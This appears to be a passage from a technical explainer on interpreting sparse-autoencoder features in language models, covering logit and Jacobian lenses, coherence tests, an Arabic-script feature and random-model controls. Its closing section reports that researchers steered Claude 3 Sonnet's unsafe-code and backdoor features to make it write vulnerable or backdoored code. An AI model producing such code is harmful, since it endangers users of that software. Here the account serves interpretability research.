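It would be easy to conclude that early features are unreadable and late ones are readable, but these three pages can't show that, because the models and SAEs differ as well as the depth:

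| Feature | SAE design | Dictionary size | Training text | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24620 | Standard | 131,072 | The Pile | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 28186 | JumpReLU | 32,768 | SlimPajama | GPT-4o-mini |
| 22555 | Gated | 65,536 | OpenWebText | GPT-4o-mini |

Feature 24620's label could also simply be wrong. Text copies of its page contain no examples to check it against.

### Two readable lists in early GPT-2

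Feature 8808 in GPT-2 small is a counterexample to the simple rule. It reads the residual stream after only one layer has written to it, yet Neuronpedia's list of its logit effects starts with ␣cybersecurity. That token is 0.33 ahead of the second, which is only 0.13 ahead of the tenth. The feature fires on about 250 of the 3.1 million sampled tokens, so it probably responds to little more than the word "cybersecurity". Feature 8790, which reads the stream at the same point, seems to do the same for "cyber".

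Feature 14602, one layer later, fires about 28 times as often. All ten of its top tokens on Neuronpedia relate to computer security, including ␣encryption. Five of them (␣hackers, ␣hacker, ␣hacking, CVE and ␣vulnerabilities) are also in feature 106's top ten, and both features lower zl more than any other token. Feature 106 is six layers later, so GPT-2 may represent security vocabulary in a similar direction from layer 2 to layer 8. The cosine similarity between the two features' decoder directions would measure how similar they are.

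### Tied and untied embeddings

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same row of numbers to read a token and to predict it. Llama 3.1 8B has untied embeddings, meaning it learns one matrix for reading tokens (the *embedding matrix*) and another for predicting them (the *unembedding*).

Tying affects what the logit lens finds near the start of the model. Write **e**<sub>v</sub> for token *v*'s embedding row and **u**<sub>v</sub> for its unembedding row. Suppose the stream contains only the embedding of the current token, *x*. Leaving out the final rescaling, token *v*'s score is:

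$$\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{e}_x=\mathbf{e}_v\cdot\mathbf{e}_x\quad\text{(tied)}$$

For the current token, the score is the squared length of **e**<sub>x</sub>. Another token can score higher only if its row is longer than **e**<sub>x</sub> by enough to offset the difference in direction. The list will therefore usually start with the token the model has just read, followed by tokens with similar embeddings. An early feature that represents the current token will produce the same kind of list.

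This is probably why ␣cybersecurity is at the top of feature 8808's list. Some of the other tokens could be real predictions, since "cybersecurity analyst" is a common phrase and both ␣analyst and ␣analysts are in the top ten. ␣Connectivity looks more like a neighbour in embedding space.

Feature 8808's direction only partly matches the embedding of ␣cybersecurity. If that token's embedding row had a length of 4, a weight of 1.22 would mean a cosine similarity of about 0.3. That is far above chance in 768 dimensions, but over 90% of the direction's squared length would still be orthogonal to the embedding.

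With untied embeddings, **u**<sub>v</sub> and **e**<sub>x</sub> come from different matrices, so the current token need not get a high score. Feature 24620 could represent hacking in a form that later layers can use, even if projecting it through the unembedding gives only noise. Comparing its encoder direction with Llama's embedding matrix would be a better way to find the tokens it responds to, but feature pages don't show this comparison.

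### Readable features at every depth

Liu and Deng made both comparisons for whole dictionaries at every layer. They used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have tied embeddings, and Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs for each model come from one series, so comparing its layers is much fairer than comparing unrelated feature pages.

For each feature *i*, with encoder direction **k**<sub>i</sub> and decoder direction **d**<sub>i</sub>, they computed two scores for every token:

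$$a_{i,v}=\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_v\qquad\qquad w_{i,v}=\text{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot\mathbf{u}_v$$

The *encoder–embedding* score *a* estimates how strongly reading token *v* would activate the feature. The *decoder–unembedding* score *w* is the usual logit weight, except that Liu and Deng first apply the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction.

#### Three tests for a token list

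They started with 23 possible measures of how coherent a list is and chose three that overlapped only moderately:

| Measure | Calculation | Coherent lists have |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | Average over pairs of top-ten tokens of 1 − (single-character edits ÷ length of the longer token) | High values |
| Cosine similarity | Average over pairs of top-ten tokens of the cosine between their embeddings | High values |
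| Top-100 entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p*, after turning the top 100 scores into probabilities *p* | Low values |

For example, "hack" and "hacks" are one edit apart and the longer word has five letters, so their Levenshtein similarity is 0.8. If all 100 scores were equal, the entropy would be ln 100, or about 4.605.

A feature had to pass all three tests. The decoder-side cut-offs were medians from one layer of each model, so they differed between models. The entropy limit was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.91 for Llama. These are the entropies of even distributions over about 2 and 18 tokens respectively, so a much less concentrated list of tokens could pass in Llama. Pass rates are therefore more useful for comparing layers of one model than for comparing models.

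On the encoder side, the entropy test's cut-offs were between 4.598 and 4.605, almost exactly the maximum. Liu and Deng didn't normalise these scores, and small scores give nearly equal probabilities, so the test separates one almost flat distribution from another. The other two tests are probably better indicators of whether an encoder-side list is readable.

#### A U-shape in Gemma and opposite slopes in Llama

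In both Gemma models, the share of features with coherent decoder-side token lists was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The encoder-side share had a similar shape. This makes sense with tied embeddings, because we can use the same matrix to identify both the token just read, which is easy to recognise in early layers, and the next token, which is easy to recognise in late layers. The encoder and decoder directions of Gemma's features were also similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of the 9B model, so we should expect their token lists to overlap.

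In Llama, the decoder-side share rose from close to zero in the first layers to over 50% at the last. The encoder-side share started very high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11, both were below 1%.

The three Llama features in the table fit this pattern. Feature 24620 comes from the part of the model where decoder-side lists are rarely coherent, and the other two come from the part where many are coherent. Early GPT-2 features with readable lists fit the left arm of Gemma's U-shaped curve, although Liu and Deng didn't study GPT-2.

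*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives some support for this reading of early layers in models with tied embeddings. It examines 3.9 million features across six models and finds that features that activate on only one vocabulary item are concentrated in layer 0 of GPT-2 small and layers 0 to 4 of Gemma. Feature 8808 reads the output of layer 0.

The depth profiles don't depend much on the exact cut-offs. When Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs from the median to anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the decoder-side profiles had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with the originals. The encoder-side profiles were less stable, with correlations as low as 0.72.

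Llama-3-70B-Instruct checked the classifications from the top five tokens, and its answers agreed well with the three tests. The average Cohen's κ was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But Liu and Deng used only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. Features that passed one or two would have been harder to classify, and the study doesn't report agreement for those.

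#### What the ablations add

In the ablation test described earlier, removing the coherent feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The size of the effect also varied with depth:

| Model and layer | Median change, coherent feature | Median change, comparison feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
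| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

The layer 5 result shows that early features in Gemma affect the logits, but it doesn't show that their purpose is to predict the next token. With tied embeddings, deleting a feature that represents the word "cybersecurity" lowers that word's logit as a side effect, even if the model used the feature only to store information about the input.

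For Llama, the logit test began at layer 16. It can't show whether the early encoder-side lists are right, because setting a feature to zero removes what the feature writes but doesn't test which tokens activate it. Liu and Deng acknowledge this. The obvious test would be to feed the model the tokens on a feature's list and record whether the feature activates.

#### Features that direct attention

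A feature can also have a clear effect that no token list would reveal. In an attention head, each position produces a *query* vector and draws most information from the positions whose *key* vectors best match that query. A feature can change either vector. For instance, a security feature might help a model connect "it" with the name of a virus mentioned earlier, without directly raising the logit of any security word.

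Liu and Deng passed every decoder direction through the query and key matrices of the next layer. For features *i* and *j* in one head, the match is:

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here **q**<sub>i</sub> is feature *i*'s contribution to the query, **k**<sub>j</sub> is feature *j*'s contribution to the key (not its encoder direction), and *d*<sub>head</sub> is the length of these vectors. They then turned each feature's scores into attention percentages, as if all the features in the dictionary were competing at once.

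A *query specialist* puts more than 95% of its attention on just ten features in at least one head. A *key hub* receives an average of more than 25% from the ten features that attend to it most. The shares varied a lot between models:

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Ablation confirmed that these features affect attention. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature in 93% to 100% of pairs, typically by a factor of at least 43. For key hubs, the direction of the effect is less clear because the researchers reported its absolute size. The effect was also small, with a median change of about 0.001 in average incoming attention, but it was still at least nine times that of the comparison features.

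In the Gemma models, features without a coherent token list tended to have stronger attention scores in most layers. Their scores overlapped substantially with those of other features, so an incoherent list isn't enough to identify an attention feature. In Llama's early layers, features that recognised particular input tokens sometimes had the stronger attention scores instead. Feature 24620 could steer attention, but its noisy token list is very weak evidence that it does.

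#### Limits of the study

The simulated attention is unrealistic because the calculation includes all 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B or 32,768 in Llama, while only a few hundred might be active in a real run. Liu and Deng suggest that the larger dictionary partly explains Llama's lower share of specialists, since each feature competes with more others. If the dictionary splits one attention signal between several features, each will also look weaker on its own. The calculation covers only the next layer, so it misses features that later attention heads use.

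Llama is the only model in the study with untied embeddings. Its SAEs also come from a different series from Gemma's, and its encoder and decoder directions are less similar. Tying is a good explanation for the contrast between tied and untied models, but the study doesn't isolate it from these other differences. Comparing two models that differ only in whether their embeddings are tied would be a much better test.

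### Query Lens

Both of Liu and Deng's token projections leave out the effects of other layers between the feature and the end of the model. *Query Lens* approximates these effects with *Jacobians*. A layer's Jacobian, *J*, is a matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for a small change in its input. Because the layer adds its output to the stream, a small change **δ** becomes **δ** + *J***δ**, or (*I* + *J*)**δ**, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

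For a feature at layer ℓ in a model whose last layer is *L*, the decoder-side scores are:

$$\mathbf{s}_i=W_U\,(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This formula treats each layer as one step, while the method handles its attention and its neurons as two. With two layers left to run, the product expands to:

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)=I+J_1+J_2+J_2J_1$$

The first term is the direct path, the only one the logit lens keeps. The other terms are the paths through the first layer, the second layer, or both in succession.

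The encoder side works backward from the feature's encoder direction, using the Jacobians of the earlier layers to estimate which replacement for the current token would most increase the feature's score. A layer's Jacobian depends on its input, so the researchers calculated the Jacobians on ordinary text from The Pile.

They tested the resulting lists of 25 tokens in two ways. For the *input score*, they found the token with the strongest activation in each of at least 20 sentences and calculated the share of these tokens in the list. For the *output score*, they steered the feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", took the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and calculated the share in the list.

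| Model | Input score, direct path | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens is much better at finding what activates a feature, but its gains on the output side are small, and for the last two models the confidence intervals overlap. Even in GPT-2 small, about 85% of the tokens that steering promoted most were missing from the Query Lens list. A feature page's positive logits therefore poorly predict which tokens will rise most under steering, and accounting for later layers this way only partly fixes the problem.

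The ordinary logit lens list had an input score of 11.7% in GPT-2 small, almost as high as its output score of 12.6%. The two percentages have different denominators, but they suggest that the list often contains tokens on which the feature fires, as expected from GPT-2's tied embeddings. The input scores in the other three models were only 1% to 4%, so this overlap isn't universal.

Output scores were lower for features in earlier layers, where more processing remains, and input scores were lower for features in later layers. Query Lens had its largest relative advantage in these cases, but its scores fell too. For a feature like 24620, the decoder-side list from Query Lens could be better than the published one and still leave out most of what the feature does.

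The lists were somewhat easier to interpret as well. GPT-5-nano rated each list from 0 to 10 for how clearly it centred on one theme. The average rating for decoder-side lists rose from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 small and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen. These ratings don't measure whether the feature actually promotes the tokens in its list.

The paper also proposes the *Subspace Channel Hypothesis* to explain why different layers respond differently to the same feature. Under this hypothesis, each later layer responds only to the part of a feature that lies in that layer's own small set of directions. To test this in GPT-2 small, the researchers fitted a simplified map from 1,000 features at one layer to a later layer's responses, and repeated this for all 66 pairs of layers. Maps to the same later layer overlapped much more than maps to different layers. However, the overlap measure, as the paper defines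 it, compares the directions of the responses, so the result is better evidence that each layer *writes* in characteristic directions than that it *reads* from them.

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* applies a similar idea to any vector in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to the stream at one position affects the final stream at that position and every later one. They then average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

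$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here **h** is the residual stream, and *t* and *t′* are token positions. Averaging gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying a vector by this matrix and then applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. For a feature, the vector would be its decoder direction. Replacing the matrix with the identity matrix *I* would give the ordinary logit lens.

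The average includes later positions, so a token near the top of the list may be one that the vector makes more likely further on, not necessarily the next word. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spiders" at the top, although the model only has to answer "eight".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such readings reflect something the model uses. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the directions that the lens assigns to two items, for example "soccer" and "rugby". The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is strong evidence that the directions can control an answer, but the task was built around naming a single word.

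On Claude models, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often produced meaningful words where the logit lens produced none. But in roughly the first third of the model, its word lists were also noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The researchers couldn't tell whether these layers lack such information or the lens fails to detect it.

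The lens also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it has none for a phrase such as "denial of service", although the researchers discuss extensions for longer expressions. A small fraction of the SAE features they examined had decoder directions that aligned with the lens's. The rest were mostly low-level features that track syntax or count things, so a cybersecurity feature is a better candidate for the lens than an average one. The text used to fit the lens also matters. He and colleagues got different top tokens when they fitted it on English and on Chinese.

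Neuronpedia added the lens soon after the paper came out. By 10 July it supported 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and Lin and Chanin report ready-made lenses for 36 models. Neuronpedia used Anthropic's library to make the matrices in its public *jacobian lens* folder.

A researcher with a Jacobian lens for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could apply it to feature 24620's decoder direction. If security words appeared at the top of the resulting list, the noise on the feature page would probably come from the logit lens. Another unreadable list would be harder to interpret, because layer 7 is in the first third of the model, where the Jacobian lens may not work either.

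## A reading checked against known facts: the Arabic-script feature

The fullest published check of a single feature's meaning is probably Bricken and colleagues' study of a feature they read as responding to Arabic script. It is number 3450 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, which they trained on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. The feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share the script.

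A script is much easier to check for than a topic. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts Arabic letters in their own blocks, so a short program can tell whether a character is Arabic. No program can do this for a topic such as hacking, because two careful readers might disagree about whether a sentence on a stolen password counts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features that are easy to test, and that a topic such as fantasy games would be hard to define this way. The Arabic result therefore shows how well a reading can hold up in an easy case, and it can't be generalized to typical readings.

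### A score for Arabic text

The researchers needed a *proxy*, a quantity that a computer can calculate for any string *s* and that stands in for "this is Arabic script". They used a likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule turns into something easy to estimate:

$$\text{score}(s)=\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

In the proxy, P(Arabic | *s*) is 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. About 0.13% of the model's training tokens are Arabic, so P(Arabic) is about 0.0013. An Arabic string therefore scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16.4, which makes the proxy close to a yes-or-no answer.

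The exceptions are tokens that hold only part of a character. For example, the tokeniser splits the letter ث into two bytes, D8 and AB. For these tokens, the researchers sampled random occurrences and based the score on the share that came from Arabic text. The score is positive whenever that share is above 0.13%, so a cut-off at zero is quite lenient.

### How often the feature is right

Arabic makes up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, about 620 times its normal frequency. The 81% is the feature's precision, or *specificity* in the paper's terms. It rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for those above 5 (see the section on histograms).

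Some of the other 19% may be errors in the proxy, which counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic even in Arabic text.

Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on specificity because it is the best way to check for a hidden second meaning. If the feature also responded to HTTP requests, for example, the histogram would contain a large block of activations on non-Arabic text. A feature that misses some Arabic, however, might still have only one meaning.

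### How much Arabic it misses

Feature 3450 misses some Arabic script. In a sample of random texts, it failed to fire on five examples of ال, the prefix "al-" that corresponds to "the". Another Arabic feature, 3134, fired in exactly those places. When the tokeniser splits a letter in two, feature 3450 typically fires only on the second part, and feature 3399 fires on the first. These gaps wouldn't show up in the example texts on feature 3450's page, for the same reason that absorption doesn't.

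The paper doesn't give the share of Arabic tokens that the feature misses. It gives a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the proxy, cut off at zero, over 40 million tokens. But we can get a bound on the missing figure. If the cut-off turns the proxy into a yes or no, then for a concept this rare the correlation *r* satisfies, to a close approximation:

$$r^2\le \text{recall}\times S$$

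Here *S* is the share of the feature's total squared activation that falls on Arabic tokens. Since *S* can't be more than 1, recall is at least 0.74², or about 55%. The feature therefore misses at most about 45% of the tokens that the proxy counts as Arabic. It could miss far fewer, because the correlation also falls when the feature fires more strongly on some Arabic tokens than on others.

Bricken and colleagues ran the same check on three other features:

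| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Main reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature may cover the first byte of Hebrew letters |
| Base64, a way of writing data as text | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal numbers |

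In two of the four cases, the low correlation comes largely from errors in the proxy. When the researchers checked random examples where the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a reading is wrong until someone has checked the disagreements. This will matter even more for a feature read as a topic, because any proxy for a topic will be rough.

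### What the feature does to the output

To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers first calculated its logit weights:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,L\,\pi\,W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{d}$$

The matrix *W*<sub>down</sub> carries the feature's direction from the 512 neurons to the residual stream. The next two factors approximate the final normalisation, with π removing the average and *L* rescaling each dimension. In the histogram of the resulting logit effects, most tokens form a large hump around zero. A much smaller hump far to the right contains Arabic characters and tokens used in writing them, such as the bytes D8 and D9. By contrast, the ten published positive weights for feature 106 fit the tail of a normal distribution.

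The Arabic-script feature's logit weights are more trustworthy than feature 106's, which leave out the effects of four later layers. In the Arabic-script feature's one-layer model, only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the neurons, so the weights cover every route from the feature to the logits.

Even in a one-layer model, the weights could overstate the feature's effect. They might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature might fire only where other parts of the model have made Arabic tokens very unlikely. The approximation of the normalisation might also be poor.

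Ablation addresses all three concerns because it uses the real model. The researchers subtracted the feature's contribution from the neurons at every position in a text, then ran the rest of the model. In one short passage where the feature fired on every token, this made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. In passages where the feature fired about half as strongly, it had a smaller effect but still helped the model predict Arabic. This evidence comes from example passages, not from an average over a large sample.

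They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed activation. The model's continuations matched the interpretation of the feature as one for Arabic script.

#### A second model

Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer model from a different random seed, with its own SAE, and looked for the feature whose activations best matched those of feature 3450. The best match also responds to Arabic script, and the correlation between the two is 0.91.

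The two features' logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but their weights on the rest of the vocabulary are nearly unrelated. The researchers think these other weights are interference, a side effect of fitting so many features into the same space. In a more extreme case, two features fire on the same abbreviation for a scientific journal and both predict the full stop after it. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated.

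This is a good reason to ignore most of a feature's logit weights. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, a retrained copy might have a feature that raises ␣hackers, but we have no reason to expect that feature to lower ␣Presbyter.

### The feature is not a neuron

The SAE would have added little if a single neuron already responded only to Arabic. To check for one, the researchers looked for Arabic script in the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly. They found only one example containing it, and the same neuron's other examples were 18 English texts and one in Cyrillic.

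The neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature's is number 489. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small fraction of the text on which it fires. The tokens with its highest logit weights include Russian and Korean ones. This mixture fits superposition, since different languages rarely occur together.

The feature's direction is spread over many neurons. It has 27 coordinates with an absolute value of at least 0.1, compared with about 12 for a random direction in 512 dimensions. The three largest in absolute value are negative, so a panel that lists only positive coordinates, as Neuronpedia's neuron alignment panel seems to, would omit them. The correlation column on feature 106's page is faulty, which matters more because Bricken and colleagues found correlation more reliable than alignment for finding similar neurons.

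### The same checks for feature 106

A researcher could run most of these checks on feature 106, but would first have to decide what counts as hacking-related. The simplest proxy is the log of the ratio between a token's frequency in security articles and its frequency in ordinary web text. If ␣malware made up one token in 2,000 in the articles and one in 200,000 in the web text, its score would be ln 100, or about 4.6. A word like "the" would score about zero.

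Adding up the scores over a whole passage would give a second proxy, for text *about* hacking. Both proxies are necessary because the feature might respond to the subject rather than to particular words. The researcher should choose the articles without looking at feature 106's top tokens, or the proxy will match the page simply because of how the articles were chosen.

Since word frequencies are a rough guide, people should also label a sample of firings by hand, without knowing how strongly the feature fired. The table shows how this would work with 100 firings from each of five equal activation intervals. The numbers are illustrative, except for the total of 28,300 firings, which is calculated from the feature's density.

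| Activation | Firings | Hacking-related in the sample | Estimated hacking-related firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 24,000 | 10% | 2,400 |
| 4–8 | 3,000 | 40% | 1,200 |
| 8–12 | 900 | 80% | 720 |
| 12–16 | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| 16–20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |

Precision is the number of hacking-related firings divided by all firings:

$$\frac{4{,}705}{28{,}300}\approx 17\%$$

Averaging the five percentages would give 65%, which is misleading because it gives the top 100 firings the same weight as the bottom 24,000. Precision for activations above 8 is 85%, so the same feature could look poor or excellent depending on the threshold. A fair report would give both figures.

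Most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest interval. Finding 10 hacking-related tokens among 100 is consistent with a true share of about 5% to 18%, which would put overall precision between 12% and 23%. It would make sense to label several hundred examples in the lowest interval and fewer at the top.

To estimate recall, the researcher also has to label tokens on which the feature *doesn't* fire. Suppose 10 of 20,000 such tokens turn out to be hacking-related. Scaled up to the 3.1 million tokens in the sample, that means about 1,560 missed tokens:

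$$\text{recall}=\frac{4{,}705}{4{,}705+1{,}560}\approx 75\%$$

Because the estimate rests on only ten cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 86%. The word-frequency proxy would save a lot of labour here, since it could pick out likely misses for people to check. The proxy isn't needed for Arabic, because a program can label all 40 million tokens.

To test the feature's effect on the output, the researcher could run a token set enrichment analysis with security tokens chosen in advance, then ablate the feature on ordinary articles and check whether the model gets worse at predicting those tokens. The ablation matters more here than it did for Arabic because it captures effects through the four later layers, which the logit weights leave out.

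### SAEs trained on random transformers

Labels can score highly even for an untrained GPT-2, as mentioned earlier. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied this problem in detail. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

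| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Random, including embeddings | Replaced all weights with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Random, keeping embeddings | Replaced all weights except the embedding and unembedding |
| Control | Kept the trained model, but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector |

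The control destroys the link between a token and its vector, so no label should work for the control's features. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features and then used them in the fuzzing test. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap was larger in smaller models. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two model sizes the researchers checked.

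The features themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero if a single token accounts for all of it. These examples come from the largest model:

| Version | Layer | What the feature fires on | Entropy | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, keeping embeddings | 16 | The word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
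| Random, keeping embeddings | 4 | The word "imported" | 0.071 | 0.948 |
| Random, keeping embeddings | 8 | Fragments of unrelated words | 0.367 | 0.660 |
| Trained | 16 | Numbers, as in street addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of people's surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Control | 16 | Assorted common words and punctuation | 0.583 | 0.472 |

Features in the random models mostly fire on one or a few tokens, so they are very easy to label. Those that fire on many different tokens tend to have labels that score badly. Only the trained model has features that fire on many different tokens and still have good labels. It is also the only model in which entropy rises from layer to layer.

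A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right. One feature in a random model scored 0.926 with a label about the token "ol", although its published examples are all words like "haunted" and "undaunted".

Random layers can preserve this much structure because text is already sparse, with any given word absent from most positions. Suppose an input is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** lists which of many possible words or concepts are present and is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)**z**, which changes the directions but leaves the same sparse **z** for an SAE to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and leave open which effect matters more.

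#### What this means for a convincing page

Even clean example texts are weak evidence that a model learned the feature. For feature 106, it would help to measure how its activation is divided among tokens. A random network could have produced much the same examples if nearly all of the activation fell on ␣hacker. Activation spread over "malware", "CVE" and "passwords" would be much harder to explain without training.

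The logit weights offer another defence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran their own random control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They asked Claude to use each feature's label to tell its top logit tokens from random ones. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. On label scores based on activations, the shuffled model had the higher median because so many of its features fired on a single token. Heap and colleagues say that label scores separated the two models well in this control, but the 2023 appendix reports that only for features that respond to more than one token.

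This defence is weaker in GPT-2 small because its embeddings are tied. If somebody randomised the layers but kept the embeddings, each token's own vector would still be in the residual stream. A feature for ␣hacker could then raise the logits of ␣hacker, ␣hackers and ␣hacking even though the layers had learned nothing.

#### The replies

The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper had a bolder title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". In the later version, they say their results show only that average label scores can't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

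According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the early responses from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic labelling method. Public feature pages rely on automatic labels too, which weakens this defence. There is some contrary evidence from chess, where Karvonen and others found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many words, needn't be rare in the input.

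The latest follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomises the SAE instead of the language model. Its SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of their weights held at or near random values. In the most successful version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

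| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with nearly fixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A "nearly fixed" direction that starts out perpendicular to a real concept can still turn until its cosine similarity with that concept is 0.6. Two random directions in this space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines which texts appear on a feature page, was also free to learn. When the researchers froze the encoder completely, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7, and the variance explained fell to 0.60.

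Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew the true directions. They generated activations from 3,200 directions, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

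Nobody seems to have published either control for feature 106's dictionary. The most informative version would be to keep GPT-2 small's embeddings, shuffle the weights of its layers and train a new SAE at the same point. If that SAE also had a feature with ␣hackers, CVE and ␣breach among its top tokens, the agreement between feature 106's label and its logits would be weak evidence of what GPT-2's layers learned.

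## A reading tested by intervention: software-vulnerability features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Changing a feature's activation while the model runs tests more directly whether the model uses that feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with features for insecure code in Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

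### What the features fire on

Three of the features concern faults or weaknesses in software:

| Feature | Text it fires on | Images it fires on | Output when researchers raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code (no. 570621 of 1 million) | Security vulnerabilities in code | People getting past security measures | Code with memory-handling errors |
| Backdoor (no. 1385669 of 34 million) | Discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program | Hidden cameras and microphones, jewellery with a concealed USB drive | Code with a backdoor, openly named as one |
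| Code error (no. 1013764 of 1 million) | Bugs and error messages | None reported | An error message for correct code |

The SAEs were trained only on activations from text, so the images are a demanding test. We wouldn't expect a feature for certain words in security advisories to fire on a photograph of a hidden camera. But the researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so we can't tell how often the features fire on unrelated pictures.

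The unsafe code feature's response to vulnerable code is weaker evidence than it looks. Templeton and colleagues found the feature by training a classifier on feature activations to distinguish secure from vulnerable code in a small set of samples. They chose the feature because it separated the two groups, so that separation isn't an independent check, but the image and steering results are.

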